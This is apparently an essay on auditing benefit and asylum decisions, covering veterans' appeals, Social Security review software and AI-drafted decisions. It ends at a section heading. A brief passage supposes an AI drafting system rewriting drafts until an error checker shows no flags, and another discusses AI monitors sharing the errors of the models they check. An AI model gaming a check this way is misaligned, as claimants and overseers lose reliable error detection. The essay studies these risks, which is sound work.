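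A random audit of unappealed denials narrows the range much more. Suppose the agency has 10,000 denials in the same proportions, with 1,000 reversed and 8,000 never appealed. Auditors read a random 200 of the 8,000 and find 20 wrong, or 10 percent, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. This suggests that between 470 and 1,130 of the unappealed denials were wrong. Adding the 1,000 reversals gives a total error rate of about 15 to 21 percent, compared with 10 to 90 percent without the audit. At five files a day, the audit would take one person 40 working days.

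This sum makes sense only if the auditors and the appeal body define an error the same way. In the best-known case of a gap between an agency's accuracy rate and its record on appeal, the definitions differed.

### The Board and the veterans' court

The Board reported 91.9 percent accuracy for appeals under its current system in fiscal year 2022. But Curda found that from 2019 to 2022, the veterans' court sent back all or part of more than 80 percent of the Board decisions that veterans appealed.

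Selection alone could in theory reconcile the two figures. Veterans appeal 8 to 9 percent of the Board's decisions to the court, according to the 2024 annual report that Hennings cites. If they appeal 85 of every 1,000 decisions and the court sends back 80 percent of those, it sends back 68. The Board's error rate for 2022 implies 81 faulty decisions per 1,000. Both figures would be right if veterans appealed 68 of those 81 and only 17 sound decisions.

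Veterans would need remarkable judgement to choose so well, and other evidence makes that very unlikely. In fiscal year 2024, the Board's quality office found 159 errors in 3,598 decisions, or at most 44 faulty decisions per 1,000. If the court was still sending back about 68 per 1,000, it found fault with more decisions than the Board considered faulty in total.

Older data from a study led by Daniel Ho are even harder to explain by selection. When the Board's reviewers found no errors in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time (SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*). The reviewers were evidently not looking for the faults that the court acted on. That would also help explain why drafts randomly chosen for this review fared no better on appeal, as Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues found in *Due Process and Mass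 Adjudication*.

The standards differ mostly on written reasons. The court defers to the Board on many questions of fact, but it expects the Board to explain its findings and answer the veteran's arguments. About three-quarters of the reasons for remand the Board recorded were inadequate explanations, which its own error categories don't specifically cover. If these accounted for three-quarters of the remanded decisions, only about 17 per 1,000 would have been remanded for any other reason, far fewer than the 81 errors the Board's definition implies. This estimate is rough because one decision can have several faults and the Board kept no record of reasons in 2020 or for half of 2022.

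In October 2025, a judge of the veterans' court set aside the denial of a claim involving exposure to Agent Orange because the Board had not addressed the veteran's arguments about a VA examiner's conduct (Mealey's, *Judge Says Board Erred In Ruling On Veteran's Benefits For Agent Orange*, 2025). The Board could still deny the claim after addressing those arguments.

Hennings cites research in which the Board, after a remand for inadequate reasons, often reached the same result with better-written reasons. Board officials also told GAO that the law doesn't define adequate reasons, which gives the court wide latitude to send cases back. They have a point, but a veteran whose argument nobody answered can't know whether the denial was right. An auditor could find out how often inadequately explained decisions also have the wrong outcome by following a random sample of remanded cases to their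 final decisions.

If the Board adopted an AI system whose drafts mentioned every argument, its remand rate might fall sharply without any more veterans getting the right outcome.

Readers can infer little about how many of the Board's decisions are wrong from its statement that the court rarely reverses them. Even when the Board has made a clear legal error, the court ordinarily has to remand the case rather than reverse, unless the record allows only one outcome, as Hennings (2026) explains in *Now More Than Ever*.

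Stichman told Congress that the court typically returns the whole case to correct a single error, so one fault can send back an appeal about several conditions. If an appeal covers four conditions and each has an independent one-in-three chance of a fault, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80 percent. The error rate per condition can therefore be much lower than the remand rate per case.

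Many remands are settlements that no judge has examined. Almost every case goes to a mediation conference, where the veteran's representative and the VA's lawyers try to settle. If they agree to a remand, they file a joint motion listing the Board's errors, and the clerk of the court grants it. Settling spares both sides full written arguments, so the VA's lawyers may sometimes concede a case they could have won. But court officials told GAO that these motions generally acknowledge a factual or legal error, or a need for more information. Because the VA makes this admission against its own interest, it is fairly good evidence of a fault.

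Hennings reports that a 2016 study of more than 4,000 single-judge decisions from the veterans' court found that outcomes varied significantly from judge to judge. The bounding example is therefore optimistic in assuming that the appeal body is always right.

The court's demand for better reasons probably explains most of the gap, and the choice of cases and the number of issues in each appeal add to it. Settlements explain how many cases go back without a ruling, but not why the VA's lawyers so often agree to send them back.

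Much less is known about the decisions that veterans don't appeal. By the Board's definition, at most about 8.9 percent of them were faulty in 2022, which would be the rate if all 81 faulty decisions per 1,000 were among the 915 that weren't appealed. By the court's standard, anywhere from 68 to 983 of every 1,000 decisions, appealed or not, could have a fault that the court would act on. The Board could narrow that range by having lawyers apply the court's standard to a few hundred randomly chosen unappealed decisions.

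### Checking the figures for 2025

Several different rates are in circulation for veterans' appeals, and it is easy to quote the wrong one:

| Rate | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | Board decisions that send at least one issue back to the benefits administration | Fiscal year 2025 |
| Over 80% | Appealed Board decisions that the veterans' court sends back in whole or part | Fiscal years 2019 to 2022 |
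| 9% | Appeals from the veterans' court that end in a reversal by the next court up | Year to September 2025 |

The last rate comes from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Appeals Filed, Terminated, and Pending*. It covers only 122 completed appeals and concerns the veterans' court's rulings, so it can't show that the Board has improved.

Hennings wrote in May 2026 that the court "returns approximately 80 percent" of the Board decisions it reviews, but his source is Curda's testimony, which covers decisions only up to 2022. He also attributes the remands in general to inadequate reasoning, whereas Curda said only that this was often the cause.

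Legal fee awards offer a rough check on whether the remand rate has changed. Under the Equal Access to Justice Act, the government pays the other side's lawyers in many of the cases it loses. *EAJA Awards For 2025* (2026), a post on a Social Security law blog, reproduces official figures showing 6,834 awards against the VA, averaging about $7,800 each. If the Board still issued about 100,000 decisions a year and veterans appealed 8 to 9 percent of them, the awards would equal about 76 to 85 percent of the 8,000 to 9,000 appeals. That is consistent with a remand rate that has barely changed, but it doesn't prove it, because awards often come long after the appeal and some may not involve a remanded Board decision.

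In fiscal year 2024, the Board remanded at least one issue in nearly 39 percent of its decisions under the current system, compared with over 60 percent under the old system, according to the law firm CCK Law. The two systems have different rules on evidence, so the lower rate doesn't show that the benefits administration's decisions have improved.

### Social Security and immigration cases in court

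Social Security's most useful court figure is the share of cases that the agency itself asks the court to send back. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* puts it at about 15 percent year after year. The agency asks only when one of its lawyers and the Appeals Council agree that the lawyer can't defend the administrative law judge's decision, even under the agency's own view of the law.

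At the 2013 level of 18,779 court cases, 15 percent would be about 2,800 a year. These remands can't be attributed to courts applying a stricter standard, because the agency applied its own. They also show that the Appeals Council can miss errors the first time it sees a case. But 2,800 is a minimum number of faulty decisions, and it can't be used to calculate an error rate for the 97 percent that never reached court.

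Courts also remand cases in which the agency defends its decision. Claimants' lawyers received 8,447 fee awards against Social Security in 2025, and *EAJA Awards For 2025* notes that lawyers get these fees in almost all cases that they win or that a court remands. That number of awards would be about 45 percent of the 2013 caseload. An auditor shouldn't quote that percentage as the current remand rate without knowing how many cases the courts decided in 2025.

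Immigration cases reach the federal courts about as rarely. Immigrants filed 7,225 cases in the courts of appeals in 2013, fewer than three for every 100 of the 253,942 matters that immigration judges completed that year. The results of so few cases can't show how often immigration judges wrongly order the deportation of people who never appeal.

### Using appeals to find problems

Appeal results show what goes wrong much better than they show how often. In 2017, the Board studied court remands in cases about disability ratings outside the standard schedule, and then trained its judges to handle that area of law differently. The Board later reviewed its own remands from fiscal year 2023 and found that most concerned medical examinations and opinions, so it set up a team to find out why. *H.R. 6698* (2025), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Board's annual report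 to identify the factors behind remands.

If three courts send back AI-drafted denials because the drafts did not address a therapist's report, the agency should check other drafts from the same version of the AI for the same omission, including drafts of decisions that nobody appealed.

Appeals can also help auditors choose which offices to examine. Suppose most offices have 10 reversals per 1,000 denials and one has 30. That office may make worse decisions, or it may be near a good legal clinic that helps people appeal. A random audit of its unappealed denials would help distinguish the two. Hennings notes that the VA doesn't publish its review results for each regional office, so outsiders can't compare offices this way.

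An agency can also use appeals to compare AI-drafted decisions with others if it assigned the claims at random, but the two groups of claimants may not be equally likely to appeal. People may accept a polished denial more readily, even if it is wrong. Suppose an agency compares 5,000 denials from each group:

| | AI draft | No AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 500 | 1,000 |
| Reversals | 250 | 400 |
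| Reversals as a share of appeals | 50% | 40% |
| Reversals per 1,000 denials | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong among 300 random unappealed denials | 36 | 24 |
| Estimated wrong denials in total | 790 | 720 |

The AI drafts look worse if the agency divides reversals by appeals and better if it divides them by denials. Both comparisons leave out people who were wrongly denied and didn't appeal. The audit of unappealed files suggests the group with AI drafts had 70 more wrong denials, but the margin of error on that difference is about 200, so the agency can't yet tell which group did worse.

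## Turning audit findings into better decisions: the disability agencies

An audit helps claimants only if the agency then corrects the faulty cases, finds and fixes what caused the errors, and checks that the fix worked. The Board of Veterans' Appeals and Social Security have tried to do this with human-drafted decisions, and the VA has had to do it with software that applies fixed rules. No agency seems to have published a full account of doing it with AI drafts.

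### A randomised test at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board started its quality review program in 1998. It sent a random 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions to a team of full-time attorneys, who were among its most talented staff. When these attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum, and the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The Board wanted the program to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions the veterans' court sent back.

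Because drafts were selected at random for attorney review, the program was in effect a large experiment. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues analysed it in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), using internal records on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Few agency quality programs have been tested so rigorously. If the review worked, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, or the court should have sent fewer of them back. Neither happened to any appreciable degree, and the estimates were precise.

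Ho and colleagues blame the way the Board used its accuracy rate. *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that the Board told Congress and the public for over a decade that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate, and that such performance figures affected its funding. Every error the attorneys recorded lowered the rate. Suppose 1,000 drafts include 300 with faults that a court might act on. If the attorneys flag all 300, the judges have a chance to fix each one, but the Board has to report 70 percent accuracy. If they flag only the 60 most obvious errors, the Board can report 94 percent, but 240 faulty drafts go out uncorrected.

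David Ames, a co-author of the study who used to run the quality office, told Stanford News that the Board was using some of its best attorneys to produce "an essentially arbitrary number". Ames was not a neutral observer, because he had designed a pilot of an alternative to the program. But the VA's general counsel had also questioned the accuracy rate, in 2010, because the court was sending back so many decisions.

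The attorneys flagged few drafts, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because the study could have detected even a small effect. At 94 percent accuracy, they would flag 60 drafts in 1,000. In recent years the court has sent back roughly 68 of every 1,000 Board decisions. If the flagged drafts were no more likely than others to come back, correcting all 60 would prevent about four remands per 1,000 decisions. With 30,000 to 60,000 reviewed cases, the study could have detected a drop of two or three per 1,000. Drafts with plain legal errors should also be more likely than others to come back, which would make the benefit larger and easier to detect.

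Judges may also have ignored the memoranda. There are no figures for the years of the study, but the Board later told GAO that judges had rejected 0.35 percent of the feedback between October 2023 and April 2024, according to GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals*. The share of errors that judges rejected was probably higher. The quality office found 159 errors in fiscal year 2024, or about 93 in seven months, so even one rejection would be 1.1 percent. The Board may have divided the rejections by all the decisions its attorneys read, about 2,100 in seven months. That would imply seven rejections, or about 8 percent of the errors, which fits what officials told Curda in 2023, that judges asked the office to reconsider about one error a month. If judges were as cooperative in earlier years, ignored memoranda can't explain much of the result.

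A third possibility is that the program improved all the Board's decisions equally. Judges who knew that an attorney might read any draft may have taken more care with every draft, and the lessons from the reviewed cases may have reached everyone through training. A comparison of reviewed and unreviewed cases can't detect a benefit that both groups share. The study therefore shows only that reviewing a draft did little for the veteran whose case it was. But the court kept sending back most of the decisions that veterans appealed, so any general improvement can't have been large.

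Ho and colleagues' explanation still seems the best. The Board's internal records support it, and it fits the court's habit of sending back decisions in which the attorneys had found no error.

An agency that buys an AI system can easily create the same conflict. If its contract requires 90 percent of drafts to be correct, as Nevada's did, and the team that chose the system also counts the errors, the team has a reason to count leniently. It would be better to have one group of auditors mark a random sample strictly and report the result to someone outside the program, and a second group look for errors to fix. Managers should be pleased when the second group finds more errors.

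### What the Board has changed since 2023

Besides the lost error data and the untracked corrections, Curda's 2023 audit found that the surviving data was inconsistent. The Board gave her two versions of its error list, one with 208 errors for fiscal year 2020 and the other with 199, and officials could not explain the difference.

The Board also knew little about why errors happened. Decisions on issues outside its jurisdiction made up about 20 percent of errors in 2020 and 2021 but only 4 percent in 2022. Officials didn't know why the share fell, so they could not repeat whatever may have worked. Most of the judges and attorneys in Curda's discussion groups found the quality office's feedback helpful. Some preferred an unofficial blog that their colleagues ran, because it covered new court rulings sooner and in more detail.

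Curda made four recommendations, and updates from 2025 give the Board's progress on each:

| Problem in 2023 | What the Board has done | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One official calculated the accuracy rate, with no written procedure | Wrote a procedure; the budget office certifies the figures | Closed |
| Nobody tracked whether judges corrected errors | Judges state whether they will make each correction | Closed |
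| No study of why errors and remands happen | Hired a consultant; sends judges monthly reports on their remanded decisions | Open |
| No study of consistency between judges | Disagrees with the recommendation | Open |

The Board has mostly fixed its record-keeping. The two open recommendations, which concern the causes of errors, matter more to veterans. Board officials have also set up a process that returns a remanded case to the judge who signed the original decision. This should help judges learn from their mistakes, though a judge may be inclined to defend the original ruling.

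The Board objects to a study of consistency because it thinks judges should be free to weigh the facts of each case differently. Curda replied that the purpose would be to find misunderstandings of the law, not to force judges to agree. This objection doesn't apply to AI systems, and an agency can compare two model versions on the same files.

### Social Security's two approaches

In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), a federal court in Washington criticised the Bellmon Review, a Social Security program that targeted judges who granted a high share of claims. The court found that the agency's preoccupation with allowance rates could make judges feel pressure to grant fewer claims, which violated the spirit of the law protecting their independence. It ordered no remedy because the agency had by then changed its approach.

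The review was also poorly designed as an audit. If auditors read only decisions by generous judges, they will find many wrongful grants and few of the wrongful denials that strict judges make. An agency that audited only the grants its AI system recommended would make the same mistake, and its reviewers would soon learn that denying claims was safer.

Some twenty years later, the Appeals Council began looking for common errors instead of generous judges. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how. The council's analysts had been writing up each case however they liked, which made the results hard to count. The council replaced these notes with an electronic form that took analysts through the legal steps of a disability claim. The form was built on a decision tree covering about 2,000 types of decision. It recorded each answer as data, so the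 council could count how often each kind of error occurred and where.

Staff turned the counts into heat maps, which are tables with darker shading for more common errors. If each row is a type of error and each column a hearing office, a fully dark row means every office is making the same mistake, and the rule may be unclear. If only one cell in the row is dark, that office probably needs training. An agency could make the same table for AI drafts, with a column for each model version.

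The council found that nearly all errors were inadvertent. Judges had developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, led to an acceptable result. Staff reviewed individual judges' decisions, put training materials online on each common reason for a remand, and made hundreds of changes to the agency's procedural manual. From 2011, judges could also use a tool called "How MI Doing?" to compare their figures with those of their office, their region and the country. It showed them why their past decisions had been remanded and linked to training on each reason.

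The evidence that the program improved decisions is weak. Glaze and colleagues report that the council's office completed 94 cases per staff member in fiscal year 2009 and 161 in 2017, and that new staff became fully productive in five months instead of 18. These figures measure speed, and the office had also introduced numerical productivity standards, which may explain some of the gains.

The best independent estimate of how much judges differ comes from a December 2017 GAO report on Social Security's hearing decisions. It estimated that a typical claimant's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge, even after adjusting for differences between claimants and offices. The gap narrowed by five points between 2007 and 2015, and officials credited training and quality assurance. But the agency also capped judges' output in those years, and the Huntington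 fraud drew attention to judges who approved nearly every claim. A narrower gap also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. If generous judges become stricter and strict judges don't change, the gap narrows, but some qualified people are denied benefits.

Much of the favourable account also comes from people who ran the program. Gerald Ray, who was deputy executive director of the office that carried it out, described it with Jeffrey Lubbers in a 2015 law review article titled *A Government Success Story*. He also co-wrote the 2022 chapter and, with Ho and David Marcus, the Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice*, which acknowledges that one of its authors led the effort. Ray's involvement doesn't make the account wrong, and he knows details that no outsider could. But the Board's program would also have looked successful if its own managers had written the only report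 on it. Nobody has tested Social Security's feedback with a random comparison.

GAO found that Social Security was running five kinds of quality review of hearing decisions, some with similar goals and possibly covering similar claims. They cost at least $11 million in fiscal year 2016. The agency had never systematically evaluated them, and that year it cut back two of the five so that staff could help speed up decisions. It agreed to assess them. Managers facing a backlog will find it hard to defend a quality program if nobody can show what it achieves. Social Security could have measured the effect of its reviews cheaply by giving feedback to a random half of its roughly 160 hearing offices first and, after a year, comparing their decisions with those of the other offices.

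### How Insight checks a decision

Social Security also used data the Appeals Council collected to help build Insight, its software for finding likely errors in decisions. Staff at the appeals level have had Insight since late 2017. Hearing offices got it in late 2018, and their staff can use it before a decision goes out.

When a decision writer runs Insight on a draft, the software extracts the findings and reasons from the text. Disability decisions follow a template with the legal steps in a fixed order, which makes this easier. Insight then retrieves the agency's data on the claimant and checks for about 30 kinds of possible error, using both fixed rules and statistical models. For example, if the draft applies a rule for people aged 55 or over, Insight can check the claimant's date of birth and flag the error if she is 48. Insight doesn't recommend an outcome or a correction, and the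 writer decides what to do about the flag.

Social Security tried Insight with volunteers in early 2017. It did not slow them down, and a large majority of survey respondents found its feedback accurate and easy to interpret. Glaze and colleagues report that internal studies later linked its use to better work and faster processing. But people who volunteer for new software may differ from their colleagues, and a writer who fixes more of the problems Insight flags has not necessarily made fewer wrong decisions, since she might resolve a contradiction by deleting the correct sentence.

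In 2019, Social Security's inspector general recommended that the agency develop metrics to show whether Insight was meeting its goals. The report, *SSA's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies in Hearing Decisions*, also found that some users doubted the accuracy of Insight's flags, and that the appeals office had not asked the agency's policy experts whether the flags adequately identified errors. The agency accepted the recommendations. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and remands as limited, and no thorough evaluation appears to have been published since.

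As described, Insight works from the text of the decision and the agency's case data, so it could detect that a decision contradicts itself, but not that it leaves out a surgeon's report. It would also be less useful for AI drafts if the drafting system could run Insight's checks itself, because the system could rewrite each draft until no flags remained, even if the decision was still wrong.

### Asking a second AI model to audit the first

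A modern language model can read the whole file as well as the decision, so it could look for evidence that the decision omitted. It could also check every draft. The Regulatory Review essay argues that AI tools may let agencies evaluate all their decisions continuously, even when their staff can read only a small sample.

Agencies may soon have more AI drafts to check. In July 2026, Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, told Congress that the VA expects generative AI to be able to automate more of its claims work, including "preliminary adjudication". He warned that even the designers of these systems may not fully understand how the systems produce their outputs, which could make errors harder to detect. Using a second model to check the drafts would not avoid this problem, because that model would be no easier to understand.

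The main worry about having one AI model check another's drafts is that both will make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. These studies used general test questions and older models, so they don't show how often today's models would miss each other's errors in a disability file. No benefits agency appears to have published a test of this kind of checking.

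Shared errors can make a second model look much better than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. In 60 of them, the first model misread a typed page, and the second model flags 54 of these errors. In the other 40, the draft omits a handwritten note that neither model can read properly, and the second model flags only four. The second model therefore finds 58 of the 100 errors, but an agency that had tested it only with seeded errors involving typed pages would have expected it to find about 90.

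Suppose the second model also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 correct drafts. Reviewers then have 148 flagged drafts. If they read only those and judged every one correctly, 42 wrong decisions would still go out. If they ignored the second model, read all 1,000 drafts and caught half of the errors, 50 would go out. If they judged every flagged draft correctly and also caught half of the errors in the unflagged ones, 21 would go out. So the second model is worth having, but most of the benefit disappears if reviewers treat unflagged drafts as safe.

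An agency can make it less likely that both models will make the same error by having the second model list the important evidence before it sees the draft, much as a second official decides a case blind. It can also use different software for each model to convert the scanned pages to text, since two models that receive the same garbled page will both miss what was on it. For some errors, a simple program is safer than a model. For example, it can compare the documents in a file with those the draft cites, since this takes little more than counting.

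People should still read a random sample that includes unflagged drafts, to find out how many errors the second model missed.

### Correcting a fault that repeats

An AI system can repeat an error in hundreds of decisions. When an auditor finds one, the agency has to correct that case, find the cause, search for the same error in decisions it has already issued, reopen any that contain it, change the system and measure again.

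Suppose an agency issues 10,000 disability decisions a month, all written by an AI system and signed by reviewers. Auditors read a random 300. Six of the decisions state that the claimant has had no mental health treatment, although the file contains a therapist's report. Six in 300 is 2 percent, which suggests about 200 such decisions a month. The sample is small, so the true number could be from about 70 to 430.

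**Correct the case.** The agency reconsiders the six claims with the therapists' reports included, and grants two that it had denied. It also immediately tells reviewers to look for therapists' reports in every file, because finding the cause may take weeks and each week of delay would add nearly 50 faulty decisions.

When an audit finds an error, the cause may be the source file, the instructions, the model or the reviewer. An auditor can test each by changing one thing at a time, without understanding how the model works.

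| Possible cause | How to test it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | Look for the report in the text that the system received | Scan or convert the page again |
| Instructions | Change the wording and run the same file again | Rewrite the instructions |
| Model | Run the same file and instructions through the previous version | Return to the previous version |
| Reviewer | Compare the saved draft with the signed decision | More time, training or a better screen |

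In all six files, the system had received the full text of the report. The report was missing from the saved drafts, so no reviewer had deleted it. The previous model version also leaves it out. But four months earlier, somebody had changed the instructions to ask for a summary of "reports from doctors". The auditors change this to "reports from anyone who treated the claimant". Because a language model can write a different draft each time, they run each file ten times with each wording. The report appears in 5 of 60 drafts with the old wording and 57 of 60 with the new one.

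The instructions caused the fault, but six reviewers also missed it. Changing only the instructions won't help reviewers notice the next omission, so the agency could also add a list of uncited documents to their screen.

The VA Office of Inspector General questioned $2.7 million in payments on automated death claims, and WHQR (2026), a North Carolina radio station, traced the overpayments to flaws in the system's predefined rules. In one case, the software paid a family more than $22,000 after attributing a veteran's death to his military service without checking for the required medical evidence.

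The agency has issued 40,000 decisions since the instructions changed, and about 800 probably have the fault. It searches for cases where the file contains a therapist's report but the decision doesn't name the therapist, and finds 1,000. Staff check each one for ten minutes, about 167 hours in all, and confirm the fault in 720. The other 280 decisions discuss the report but refer to it by the clinic's name.

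The search may also have missed some cases, so auditors read a random 500 of the other 39,000 decisions. They find one more with the fault, which suggests the search missed about 80. The clerk who filed the report in that case had labelled it "LCSW", an American abbreviation for a clinical social worker. When the agency adds the abbreviation to its search, it finds 70 more people it would not otherwise have contacted, bringing the total to 790 cases.

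Of the 790 decisions, 300 were grants and 490 were denials. The agency should reopen the denials without waiting for appeals, because many of the claimants will never appeal. It writes to all 490 to explain the fault, and officials who haven't seen the first decisions decide the claims again. At five files a day, this takes 98 working days of staff time. The officials grant 150 of the claims. Some of these new grants may only reflect ordinary disagreement between officials, but nobody had properly considered the claimants' evidence before, so the agency should accept them and pay benefits from the original date. It should leave the original 300 grants alone unless the missing report affects the amount or start date of the payment.

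The law may limit how long an agency has to reopen a decision. Social Security can reopen a disability insurance claim for any reason within 12 months of the first decision notice, but after that it needs good cause, and the limit is normally four years. An agency that audits once a year could therefore miss the period when wrong decisions are easiest to correct.

Agencies don't always finish correcting the wrong decisions that audits find. The VA wrongly denied some veterans' claims before fully considering conditions that might be linked to smoke from burn pits, where the military burned its waste. According to the notes for *Veteran Oversight Now*, the VA inspector general's podcast, the VA had not taken all the corrective actions for these veterans. Someone should keep a list of every affected claimant and report how many are still waiting for a new decision.

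**Changing the system.** Before using the new instructions, the agency tests them on several hundred old files, including many that the AI system handled correctly. An instruction to discuss every report could make drafts so long that reviewers stop reading them closely, or lead the system to treat a receptionist's note as a medical opinion.

The change also has to happen quickly. In 2020, the VA introduced software that decides claims for burial benefits. When the rules change, benefits staff write new requirements for the department's technology office, which updates the software. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits Being Incorrectly Processed* (2025) describes the effects of late updates. The inspector general's team sampled 150 automated claims from January 2023 to March 2024 and estimated that 10,300 of 12,500, or 83 percent, contained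 an error, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. An error didn't necessarily mean a wrong payment. But an AI system with outdated instructions or an outdated legal database could make the same mistake in every draft, so the agency should be able to send the affected claims to human drafters until it has updated the system.

The agency then measures again how often the AI system's drafts omit a therapist's report. It takes 100 of the roughly 400 files a month that contain one and has the system write two drafts for each, one with the old instructions and one with the new. The report is missing from 50 of the drafts written with the old instructions and from three of those written with the new. The test is inexpensive and puts no claimant at risk, because nobody uses these drafts to decide a claim.

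It doesn't show whether the signed decisions are better, since the warning alone might have been enough for reviewers to catch the omissions. So for one month the agency randomly splits the 400 files in half. Reviewers get drafts made with the new instructions for one half, and drafts made with the old instructions plus the warning for the other. Auditors check all 400 signed decisions for the omission before the agency issues them, so that any errors can be corrected. The omission appears in 4 of the 200 decisions with the new instructions and 20 of the 200 with the warning. The difference is eight percentage points, with a margin of error of about five, so the new instructions prevent more omissions than the warning does.

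Without a comparison group, the agency might credit the new instructions with an improvement that had another cause. Agencies tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the next month will probably be better whatever they do.

The improvement probably won't be noticeable in the agency's overall error rate. The fault led to about 150 wrongful denials in four months, or about 38 a month. If the agency prevented all of them, the share of decisions with the wrong outcome would fall by about 0.4 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error of a monthly audit of a few hundred files.

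The agency should keep the finding open until this measurement is complete, and someone outside the team that runs the AI system should decide when to close it. Otherwise the agency may close it without fixing the problem, as the VA did with its analyst's 2020 report on automated death claims. The six original files are also worth keeping as a permanent test to run whenever the agency changes the model or its instructions.

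## Auditing immigration decisions while clearing a backlog

Finding and fixing errors takes staff time, which an agency with a large backlog is reluctant to spare. The Home Office's asylum work since 2022 is a well-documented example. Caseworkers made nearly all of the asylum decisions without AI drafts, so the record mainly covers rushed human decisions.

In December 2022, the British government promised to clear its "legacy" asylum claims, those made before a new law took effect that June, by the end of 2023. The Home Office made more than four times as many first decisions in 2023 as in 2022, according to *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. Free Movement's *Briefing*, written by immigration lawyers, reports 49,094 decisions in the last three months of 2023. In December 2023, officials made 16,849 decisions but held only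 4,893 interviews. Officials can sometimes grant a strong claim without an interview, and 96 percent of Sudanese applicants, for example, succeed, so the low number of interviews doesn't necessarily mean that officials were careless.

The department declared the legacy backlog cleared, but 97,787 claims, most of them newer, were pending at the end of 2023. By June 2026, 40,168 people were waiting for a first decision, the lowest number since March 2019, according to Euronews' *UK asylum applications drop by more than a fifth* (2026).

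To decide asylum claims faster, the Home Office hired more than 800 caseworkers in the first nine months of 2023. It did not test whether they could analyse evidence, make decisions or write, according to *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) by the borders inspectorate, ICIBI. Caseworkers who left had typically stayed about 11 months. Managers told the National Audit Office that a new caseworker needs about seven months to become fully effective, so a typical leaver was fully effective for perhaps four months.

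The Home Office also introduced a two-hour limit for asylum interviews in 2023 and later allowed an optional extra half hour. At the time of the inspectorate's 2021 report, interviews had no time limit and 2.1 percent needed a follow-up. Between October 2024 and June 2025, 17.7 percent did. In February 2025, up to three-quarters of the interviews held to correct an earlier one were needed because the caseworker had handled the first one badly. The department told inspectors that since November 2024 it had allowed at least two and a half hours for each interview, and up to three where necessary.

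### How the Home Office scores a decision

The Home Office checks a sample of asylum decisions and records the results in software called Calibre. The assessor first grades each error. A minor error doesn't affect the outcome or detract from the reasoning. A significant error is a serious weakness or omission in the reasoning. A critical error, labelled a "fail" error in the scoring rules, means the outcome "cannot necessarily be relied upon".

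The worst error then determines the decision's quality score, from QS1 to QS5. ICIBI calculated the shares here from Home Office data on 3,040 decisions by the main adult asylum teams in the year to October 2025.

| Score | What the assessor found | Home Office category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| QS1 | Less than 20% minor errors | Satisfactory | 39% |
| QS2 | 20% or more minor errors | Satisfactory | 15% |
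| QS3 | At least one significant error | Unsatisfactory | 23% |
| QS4 | At least one fail error, but the outcome is "probably correct" | Unsatisfactory | 18% |
| QS5 | At least one fail error, and the outcome is "probably wrong" or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding or modern slavery | Unsatisfactory | 6% |

Suppose a man says that police detained him twice for joining protests, and the Home Office refuses his claim. If the letter's only error is misspelling his town, the decision gets QS1. If the letter considers one detention thoroughly but barely mentions the other, the assessor might record a significant error and give the decision QS3. If the caseworker disbelieved him because of a report about a different country, that could be a fail error. The score would then be QS4 if the assessor thought the claim would probably have failed anyway, and QS5 if not.

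The difference between QS4 and QS5 therefore depends on a guess about a decision that the assessor has just found unreliable. If the interviewer never asked about the second detention, the file may not contain the evidence needed to make that guess. A blind re-decision wouldn't help unless somebody first asked the applicant the missing questions.

### Quality before and after the backlog drive

The Home Office wants at least 75 percent of decisions to score QS1 or QS2. Between July 2019 and December 2020 it met this target in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others. The share fell from 72 percent in 2022/23 to 52 percent in 2023/24, according to Asian Lite's *Only half of asylum decisions meet its quality standards* (2024).

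| Period | Satisfactory, Home Office figure | Satisfactory, inspectors' calculation | Decisions the inspectors counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 72% | none | none |
| 2023/24 | 52% | 45% | 998 |
| 2024/25 | not in the inspection report | 51% | 3,069 |
| Year to October 2025 | 62% | 54% | 3,040 |

The inspectors left out several teams, including those for children and detained people. They also left out two offices whose records mixed adults with children. These omissions may explain why their figures are lower, but the inspectors could not reconcile the two calculations for the year to October 2025.

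The fall in quality scores in 2023/24 coincided with the backlog drive, and the National Audit Office concluded that relaxed recruitment had reduced the quality of decisions. But the Home Office had also changed its scoring method in October 2022, halfway through 2022/23, when the score was 72 percent, and caseworkers were starting to apply a new law with a higher standard of proof. The drive probably caused much of the fall, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other changes.

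The audit was also weakest when it was most needed. ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023* found that the Home Office had put productivity ahead of routine quality checks. It was supposed to check 3.5 percent of decisions. The 998 decisions scored for the whole of 2023/24 equal about 2 percent of those made in the last quarter of 2023 alone, although the quarterly total includes teams the inspectors left out. Staff had formally checked only one withdrawn claim. The Home Office treats a claim as withdrawn if, for example, the applicant fails to return a form, and it recorded 9,087 withdrawals in the last quarter of 2023.

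With 998 decisions, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so chance can't explain the low score. But the sample was too small to compare the department's 15 units, because with about 67 decisions from each, the margin would have been about 12 points.

### Reconciling 42 percent with 6 percent

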